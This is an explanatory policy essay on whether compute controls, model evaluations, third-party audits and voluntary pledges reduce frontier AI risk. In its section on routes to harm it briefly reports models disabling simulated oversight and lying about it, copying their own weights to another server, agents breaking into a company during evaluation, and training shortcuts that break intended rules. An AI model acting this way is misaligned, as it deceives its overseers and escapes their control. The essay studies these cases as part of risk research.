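# Do compute controls, evaluations and third-party audits reduce frontier AI risk?

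## Frontier AI risk and the three kinds of measure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text and software, answer scientific questions and, with the right tools, operate a computer on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its results on a broad set of general tests are no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category when newer ones overtake it, without losing any of its abilities.

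Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass casualties, very large damage, or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. It excludes other concerns of regulators, such as biased decisions, copyright and job losses. Governments and AI companies have adopted three kinds of measure against catastrophic risk. A compute control is a rule on who may obtain or use AI chips, or on how much computation may go into a model. An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. In a third-party audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard.

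Few companies can build a frontier model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A regulator therefore has only a handful of companies to monitor, but also very few cases from which to learn whether monitoring works.

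Frontier AI advanced considerably during 2026. In November alone, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google added three models to its Gemini 4 line, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, that he had produced with help from a research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Exame also relays a report by the news site Axios, in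 which OpenAI and Anthropic employees said that some unreleased models outperform everything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research, and have been harder to control in internal tests.

### Routes to harm

The most familiar route is misuse, in which a person or a state uses a model to attack others. The evidence is already fairly concrete for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same skill to repair the flaws, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more.

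The evidence on biological misuse is thinner and more indirect. Models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a weapon. The tests did not show that the models would help. An attacker would also need materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much these requirements still hinder attackers.

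Harm can also occur without an attacker. An AI agent, a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight, may take actions that nobody authorised. This is partly because developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning, which gives a model a higher score for certain results. If the score captures only part of what the developers want, training can favour shortcuts that earn the score but break the intended rules. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026; in one, in July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

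In the extreme case, which Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system needs abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

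The experimental evidence is mostly fragmentary. In laboratory settings, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems at that time lacked the abilities for real loss of control. However, their evidence stops before December 2025, and the November accounts from inside the two companies are a reason to treat that conclusion as tentative.

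These harms can occur before a public release, because an agent can misbehave during training or while a company's own staff use it for research. According to Exame, Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks. A check just before release comes too late to prevent harm at these earlier stages.

### Where each measure acts

Compute controls act on the inputs to AI development. A developer needs data, skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and the chips that supply this power are the easiest input to count and withhold. A government can restrict chips without knowing what a particular model can do, but computing power is only an imprecise proxy for danger. Developers now get much of their improvement from techniques they apply after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers, so a limit on training alone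 can miss part of that gain.

Evaluations change what people know about a model. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes its members' usual process. A developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially assist with weapons development. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing does not itself change the model, so all the protection comes from the steps that follow.

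Audits examine the developer as a whole. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance practices, so a rigorous test of one model can still give a false picture of the company. Testing a model does not reveal how well the company guards the weights against theft, or how managers decided to release the model.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

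People often use these terms interchangeably, which makes it easy to mistake a limited exercise for a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the terms by what each kind of work is meant to establish.

An evaluation measures or characterises something, and doesn't require anyone to have made a claim beforehand. For example, testers might give a model a program with a known security flaw and count how often the model finds and exploits it.

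Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. For example, a company might state how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model, and an outsider could compare that figure with records of the hardware's use. The comparison may confirm the claim, refute it or be inconclusive, but it does not show whether the model is dangerous.

An audit may include both kinds of work, and it also judges the results against a standard. For example, if a company's published policy requires certain security controls before any model above a given threshold goes into use, an auditor would read the internal test results, inspect the controls, interview staff, and report whether the company met its own requirement. In 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Despite the unusual access, this was an outside evaluation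 of the company rather than an audit, because METR was not judging the company against a standard.

An evaluation can involve outsiders without being a third-party audit. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for outsiders: confirming a developer's own work, testing its safety conclusions by independent methods, and supplementing its staff. An outside biologist who designs a test because the company has no biologist available is supplementing its staff. The work may be excellent, but it does not check anyone's claims.

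Although developers know their systems best, Brundage and colleagues distrust companies "checking their own homework" because close-knit teams tend to overlook or rationalise warnings, and a company may not foresee every risk that its product creates for others. The company also has money and market position at stake, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders who work only from public information avoid this conflict of interest but often cannot see enough to judge, which is why the definition of an audit requires non-public access.

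### From a rule to less harm

A measure lowers risk only if a sequence of events follows from it:

*rule → changed behaviour by a company or state → fewer or weaker dangerous systems, or better safeguards → less harm*

A chip export ban acts before models are trained, so it reduces risk only if several things follow. Sellers must stop selling, and buyers must fail to find equivalent chips elsewhere. Developers in the target country must then train weaker models, or train them later, and those models must be ones that would otherwise have contributed to a catastrophe. Even if every seller obeys the ban, the risk may not change, because buyers may get similar results from older chips or the danger may come from another country's models.

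Evaluations come later, when a company or government decides what to do about a particular model. If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through a hard step in making a pathogen, the developer can reduce the risk by delaying the release or blocking such requests. Releasing the model on schedule without changes leaves the risk as it was. A law that requires evaluations but attaches no consequences to the results therefore relies on whoever reads them to act voluntarily.

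An audit checks a company's behaviour against its policy and can expose a failure to follow it. Someone with power over the company, such as its board, a large customer, an insurer or a regulator, must then make it comply. Brundage and colleagues suggest that merely expecting an independent review may lead a developer to invest in safeguards earlier. This is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility rather than a measured effect.

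Information has sometimes changed developers' behaviour. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that, according to Brundage and colleagues, the developers then addressed. The extra safeguards of 2025 followed from inconclusive tests for biological risk. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in the summer of 2026 because the US government had asked for time to have the model's capabilities assessed. The public release came on July 9. Whether the government's request made anyone safer depends on what the assessors found and what OpenAI changed as a result.

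Sometimes an evaluation provides information without settling what the developer will do. Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which it defines roughly as a doubling of the earlier pace that can plausibly be attributed to AI. METR estimated that the company's actual pace had come close to double. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the estimate as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. At that point the finding had led to an argument about whether the threshold had been crossed, and any reduction in risk still depended on what Anthropic would do next.

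### Why the effects are hard to measure

Aviation regulators can count crashes, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and that absence is very weak evidence of whether safety measures work. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and that a measure cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 95% without the measure and about 97.5% with it. An observer who began with even odds that the measure works would, after five such years, have reason to raise that probability only to 50.6%.

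Comparisons do not help much either. A medical trial gives a drug to some patients and withholds it from others, but a law usually applies to all the developers in a country at the same time. Voluntary measures do leave some companies out, but the ones that sign up may already have been more careful. There are also few companies to compare, since Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Countries make an even smaller sample. The United States and China together produced almost nine-tenths of the notable models of 2024, and they differ in too many ways to attribute a difference in outcomes to one policy. Models also change every few months, so comparing outcomes before and after a policy means comparing different technology.

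ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The METR study shows how unreliable self-reports can be. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). These figures measure different things, since one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also doubted the benchmark figure, because the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain.

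Outside access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but readers still have to take the central conclusions largely on trust.

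Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether AI risk management works in practice. They describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Outsiders can observe mostly the middle of the sequence. They can ask whether a company delayed a release, restricted access or strengthened a safeguard, and whether it would have done so anyway. Smaller incidents offer some further evidence, but their number also rises when companies look harder and report more.

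## How to tell a substantive measure from a symbolic one

Two AI companies can publish identical testing policies when only one of them follows its policy, and reading the policies won't reveal which. Sociologists have studied this problem in schools, hospitals and corporations since the 1970s. Scholars of international relations have studied the related problem of how a government can tell whether another government means what it promises. Research from the two fields provides most of a test for whether a measure constrains anyone, but separate questions are needed to determine whether it also lowers risk.

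### Rules adopted for appearance

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures because they are expected to have them. Laws, professions and public opinion establish what a proper organisation looks like, and an organisation that adopts the expected features gains legitimacy and resources even if the features do nothing for its work. When pollution became a public issue, for example, new professions and programmes grew up around it, and organisations adopted them. The more usual explanation for such features is that they help people coordinate complicated work.

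The features an organisation is expected to have often get in the way of its work. It can then keep the formal policy without following it day to day, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The signs they list include vague goals, missing data on results, and ceremonial inspections. In their example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore cure rates. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments often accept credentials at face value, partly because a close inspection implies distrust. An outside check of an AI company could also become ceremonial if nobody involved wants a bad result.

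Meyer and Rowan's examples illustrate their theory but don't test it. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed an actual case over six years. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some carried the programmes out, while others announced them but left their actual investments unchanged.

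A gap between a firm's policy and its practice can arise without hypocrisy. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A test for symbolic measures therefore works better if it examines duties and conduct rather than sincerity.

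Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling, as in the share buybacks, when means–ends decoupling was more important. In means–ends decoupling, an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but may not achieve the goal, because the required activity has little to do with it. Suppose an AI company runs every biological test that its policy lists, on time, but the tests consist of written questions that reveal little about whether a novice could grow a virus. The company has then complied with its policy without reducing the risk. Bromley and Powell add that organisations in this position tend to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals.

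*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) argues that this failure is most common where outsiders find it hard to understand practices, causes and results. The paper is about voluntary sustainability standards, but frontier AI is at least as opaque.

Turning a policy into law doesn't automatically solve either problem. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but didn't clearly define "discrimination". According to a summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, employers had to work out what the law meant and measure their own compliance. A grant abstract on Grantome for her later research describes the internal offices and procedures they created as "symbols of attention to law". It was still unclear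 how far these structures influenced employees to assert their rights. An AI law that requires "appropriate" testing and lets each developer decide what is appropriate would encourage the same response.

### Promises that cost something

A government that has no intention of fighting can still gain by threatening to fight, so the threat alone carries little information. A costly signal is more informative because a bluffer would be unlikely to send it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands, for example by making a public threat, so that voters will punish them if they back down.

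Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this distinction combines two properties: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what happens later. Separating them gives four mechanisms. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

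| Mechanism | When the sender pays | What the cost depends on | AI example from Imbrie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only for breaking the promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | Nothing; the money is gone | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | Nothing; the payments are fixed | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
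| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can offset the cost through later actions | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Quek ran experiments on how credible people found each kind of signal. Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments measured what observers believed, not whether senders kept their word. Still, they are a reason to give little weight to an AI pledge if the only penalty for breaking it is a few days of bad press.

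A high cost doesn't prove sincerity either. Nobody bluffs in Fearon's model, but he acknowledged that its logic doesn't hold in every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) showed that bluffing becomes possible again in a model where mobilising troops both costs money and improves the chance of winning a war. An AI company's spending on safety research is similarly ambiguous, because the research may also make the product easier to sell.

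A promise can also become harder to keep after a company makes it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, expects AI companies' voluntary commitments to share information with the US government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more burdensome (CNAS, 2025). A company that can withdraw from a promise has the most reason to do so when the promise starts to constrain it.

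### Six questions

These findings lead to six questions that one can ask of any measure:

1. Is the duty specific enough that a breach can be recognised?
2. Does someone independent check it, with enough access?
3. Does a bad finding change a decision or bring a penalty?
4. Is the bound party unable to drop or rewrite the duty alone?
5. Does the duty reach the route to harm it is meant to block?
6. Is there evidence that behaviour changed compared with what would have happened otherwise?

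Questions 1 to 4 test whether a measure is substantive, meaning it binds someone. Questions 5 and 6 test whether it is effective, meaning it lowers the risk it targets.

The duty has to be specific because, as Edelman's study of employers shows, regulated parties can judge their own compliance when the law leaves the key term undefined. Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremonial inspection shows why the check must be independent and have real access. The question about consequences comes from the theory of costly signals. The consequence need not be a fine, since a cancelled release can cost a company far more. The fourth question matters because a penalty doesn't deter a company that can abolish it first. Companies do change their promises, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. The word "alone" allows for legitimate revision, so a duty that a regulator can update after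 consulting the public still passes.

The fifth question tests for means–ends decoupling, in which a measure is implemented but does little to achieve its goal. The sixth requires a comparison and is usually the hardest to answer because there are so few developers to compare.

Answers to the first four questions come in degrees, but a strong answer to one does not make up for failing another. A billion-dollar fine has no force if nobody can recognise a breach, and a perfectly clear duty has little force if nobody checks for compliance. A measure that fails one of the four may still be close to binding, and identifying the missing part shows what a legislator or company would need to fix.

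Here, a "substantive" measure is one that is binding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the word differently. It defines "substantive regulation" as limits on what developers may do with AI systems, and "process regulation" as limits on how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient would be substantive regulation in the paper's sense, and a nutrition labelling rule would be process regulation. By the definition used here, the labelling rule is substantive if inspectors enforce it, and the ban is symbolic if everyone ignores it.

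### Rewriting an empty pledge

Imagine a company that promises: "We will test our models responsibly." It could ask a model three questions on the morning of the release and claim to have kept its word. No critic could prove otherwise, because the promise specifies no test, date or standard. A first rewrite fixes that (the figures, like the company, are invented):

> Before anyone outside the development team uses a new model, we will run the biological tests listed in the annex, with at least 200 hours of expert elicitation. If the model completes more than 20% of the tasks, we will not deploy it until our safeguards block at least 99% of the requests in a fixed set of attacks.

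Elicitation is the effort that evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability. Without a minimum, the company could get a reassuring score by testing half-heartedly. The second sentence has the form of what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls an if-then commitment, which he presents as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing development unnecessarily. The pledge now passes the first question, but only the company knows whether it has kept it. So the company adds:

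> The regulator will choose an outside evaluator, who will repeat the tests on the model without its safeguards, test the safeguards separately, and read our internal results. The evaluator will publish the findings. We may remove only details that would help someone build a weapon, and the regulator will see the full text.

Each detail closes a gap. If the company chose the evaluator, it could choose a lenient one, or decline to rehire a strict one. The limit on redactions rules out cuts for commercial reasons, like those Anthropic made to METR's evidence. At this point, though, the evaluator could publish an alarming report and the company could release the model the next day. A third clause attaches a consequence:

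> We will not deploy the model until the evaluator confirms that it meets these conditions. If we deploy it anyway, we will withdraw it within 24 hours and pay a fine of 5% of our annual revenue.

The company still owns the document and can delete that clause on the day it becomes inconvenient. The last addition takes that power away:

> These duties are a condition of our licence to operate. Only the regulator can change them, after a public consultation.

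A company cannot write this last clause by itself, because it cannot license itself. The clause needs a law, or at least a contract with someone who can sue. A contract with a large customer would technically pass, since neither side could change it alone. But it would be weaker than a law if the customer also wanted the model quickly and both sides agreed to waive the tests.

The rewritten duty has drawbacks that the original did not. A 20% limit may be too high or too low, and a fixed set of attacks will go out of date as attackers find new ones. A regulator that can revise the annex reduces this problem if it has staff who understand the tests.

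### Binding without working, and the reverse

Even if the invented company obeys every clause, a catastrophe could still happen by a route that the tests don't cover. An AI agent could break out of its test environment during training, before the duty to test applies. A terrorist could use another developer's model that isn't subject to the licence condition. In both cases the measure is substantive but fails the fifth question.

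A measure can also address the right danger but fail the sixth criterion. If the company had already planned to run the same tests and would have fixed the same weaknesses, the law changed the paperwork but did not reduce the risk. The most persuasive evidence of an effect would show what the company had planned, what the check found, and how the plan then changed. A company's statement that it "takes the results into account" does not establish any of these. Records from before the check can help, as can a comparison with a similar developer the rule doesn't cover.

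A binding duty could even do harm if it requires an uninformative test, because safety staff who are documenting that test have less time for a useful one. Bromley and Powell describe this diversion of resources.

Measures that fail the first four questions sometimes work anyway. Meyer and Rowan wrote that people who publicly support a policy also "commit themselves to making things work out backstage", and that the good faith ceremony creates may be the best way to get real effort from them. They took no position on whether the overall result is good for society. An AI company's safety team, even if hired mainly for appearances, may include people who take the job seriously and object to a dangerous launch.

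A request can also have effects, as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 showed. Whether a measure is binding still matters, because the influence of an unenforced measure tends to depend on circumstances. A binding duty is supposed to hold even if committed staff leave, the public loses interest, or a rival's launch makes a delay much more expensive.

### Do pledges prepare the way for law?

Defenders of voluntary pledges can object that this test ignores what a pledge may lead to later. Even a vague promise puts a company on record and gives legislators a text to build on, and some AI pledges did later become law. A pledge also makes it awkward for a company to call the same duty unworkable when legislators propose it. Casper and colleagues, for example, answer the complaint that new legal duties would burden developers by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed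 publicly to risk assessments and staged deployments.

That is a real effect, and it counts under the sixth question if the law would have come later or not at all without the pledge. But the pledge is not binding in the meantime, so if the law follows after three years, the pledge will have constrained none of the models released during those years.

A pledge may also delay legislation. Meyer and Rowan list promising reform as one way an organisation can deal with a gap between its formal structure and its work, and a believable promise may persuade legislators to wait. If legislators borrowed a pledge's wording for a bill and the companies that signed the pledge supported the bill, that would count in the pledge's favour. If those companies instead cited the pledge as a reason to reject the bill, the pledge probably slowed legislation down.

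### The dispute over evidence

The sixth question is open to a more serious objection: a government that insists on evidence of effect may wait too long.

The dispute was at first about the risks themselves. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and 15 co-authors argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" AI policies only if the evidence for the risks meets a high standard. Several of them returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued similarly when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. This position has some merit, because a costly rule based on a mistaken view of the danger can be hard to undo and can distract from better ones.

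Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies control much of it and disclose it selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study harms more when they are easy to measure. A run of good luck can look like proof of safety, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful launches before its fatal one in 1986. Industries have exploited this kind of uncertainty before. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

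"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" accepts that limited understanding can justify postponing limits on what developers may do, but argues that it is also a reason to impose duties that produce information now. The paper lists 15 goals for such regulation, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It found that, as of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions it examined, including the European Union, fully required independent third-party risk assessments.

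The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring. They object that it gave regulators no particular role in any of these, and that its four "milestones", such as a taxonomy of risks, were so vague that existing reports had arguably already met them. They therefore think the article fails a test much like the first of the six questions. They also report that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a good reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

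Casper and colleagues are less convincing on the burden of paperwork. They call the risk of imposing some extra paperwork "practically negligible", although research on decoupling suggests that paperwork can crowd out the work it is supposed to document. They do see part of the problem, which is that companies have an incentive not to write down dangers because a written warning can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. They therefore want the law to require documentation and give outsiders access to it, and they want courts to be able to compare different developers' safety documents. These additions would help keep the duties from becoming symbolic, but they also make them more demanding than simple paperwork.

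Separating evidence that a risk exists from evidence that a measure works answers much of the objection. The sixth question is only about the measure, and "unknown" is a legitimate answer. A government can reasonably adopt a rule against an unprecedented danger before anyone knows whether the rule will work, if the rule is binding and addresses a credible route to harm. Its supporters cannot reasonably count its adoption as a reduction in risk, but they can make it easier to find out later whether the rule works. For example, a law could require a developer to record its planned release date and safeguards before an outside test begins, so that anyone with access to the record could see what the test had changed.

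## Voluntary pledges: the White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, and sharing information about risks. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

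*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to check whether the companies had kept their commitments. It also notes that the July version covered only models more powerful than every model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

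### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the text. They checked whether each company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what each phrase described. A company received a 1 for an indicator if they did, and a 0 if the evidence was insufficient or the search found none. Two of the researchers each scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator separately and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

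The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for misuse and dangerous abilities, using insiders and outside experts | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
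| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% (see below) |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Label or watermark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

The security of model weights matters for catastrophic risk because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% for this commitment, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. Their detailed scores give an average of 23%, with ten companies at zero. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which is among the zeros in the abstract but has full marks in the detailed table. On either count, most of the companies had published nothing that met any of the three security indicators.

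The 92% score for watermarking is inflated because many companies earned full marks only because they don't make audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The testing score obscures differences between companies, since only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every risk area named in the commitment. They were also the only two with agreements that gave a US government institute direct access to their models.

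The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the gap is poor evidence that signing changed anyone's behaviour. Six of the seven July signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six averaged 74%. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37%, which is below the September average. Inflection is only one company, but its score fits the suspicion that the date of signing didn't explain the gap.

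### What a disclosure score can miss

This method treats an undisclosed practice as absent, although the companies promised to publish evidence of what they did only under the commitment on public reporting. They have the strongest reason to withhold details about security, because a detailed description of their defences could help an attacker. The 17% therefore does not measure how well companies protect their weights, and a company that scored zero may have excellent security. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more.

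The method can also err in a company's favour. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company also did something contradictory, partly because they could not define success for phrases such as "advancing privacy". A high score may therefore reflect a formal policy that the company does not follow in practice.

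The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. For example, all 16 publicly described what their models can do, but they also do this to sell them. The automated part of the search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first of them signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report within six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether anything changed.

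### Responsible Care: a pledge with measured results

The chemical industry offers better evidence, because American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners have signed a pledge. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members had to endorse the codes, but in the early years the association did not require outside checks or punish members that fell short.

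King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members from 1987 to 1996. For more than 3,000 facilities, they estimated the toxic emissions normal for a plant of that size and industry, giving more weight to more harmful chemicals, and measured how far each plant departed from that estimate. Members did not improve faster than non-members once the programme had begun, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. Members also tended to pollute more than comparable companies, as one would expect if some had joined for the reputation.

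Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data up to 2001 and a statistical method meant to correct for such differences. They reached the harsher conclusion that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Both studies rely on emissions that the plants themselves reported.

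The same two economists also found that Responsible Care reduced industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds, so a pledge without sanctions seems to have failed on pollution but worked on accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If that carries over to AI, companies should be more willing to keep a promise to prevent the theft of their weights than a promise to delay a profitable model that might endanger strangers. The trade association later made certification by outside auditors a condition of membership, so King and Lenox's findings apply only to the original programme.

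### Commitments that companies weakened

AI companies have also rewritten their promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades nine developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral and xAI all failed.

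Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, using 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba and the three companies with failing grades did not answer the survey. Their grades may partly reflect not responding, and the scores for 2023 have the same problem.

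The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". This finding deserves more weight than the letter grades, which depend on how strict the reviewers are, because anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of caution, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so a panel with other views might well have graded more generously. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who release their weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them.

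Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He cited the growth in responses as a sign that the companies care. This growth shows interest in the grades, but he gave no example of a decision they changed.

### The accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The sixth executive was Elon Musk, whose AI company appears in news reports as both xAI and SpaceX. All of these companies except Musk's had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon also signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord.

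The accord fills a single page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. It sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
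3. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

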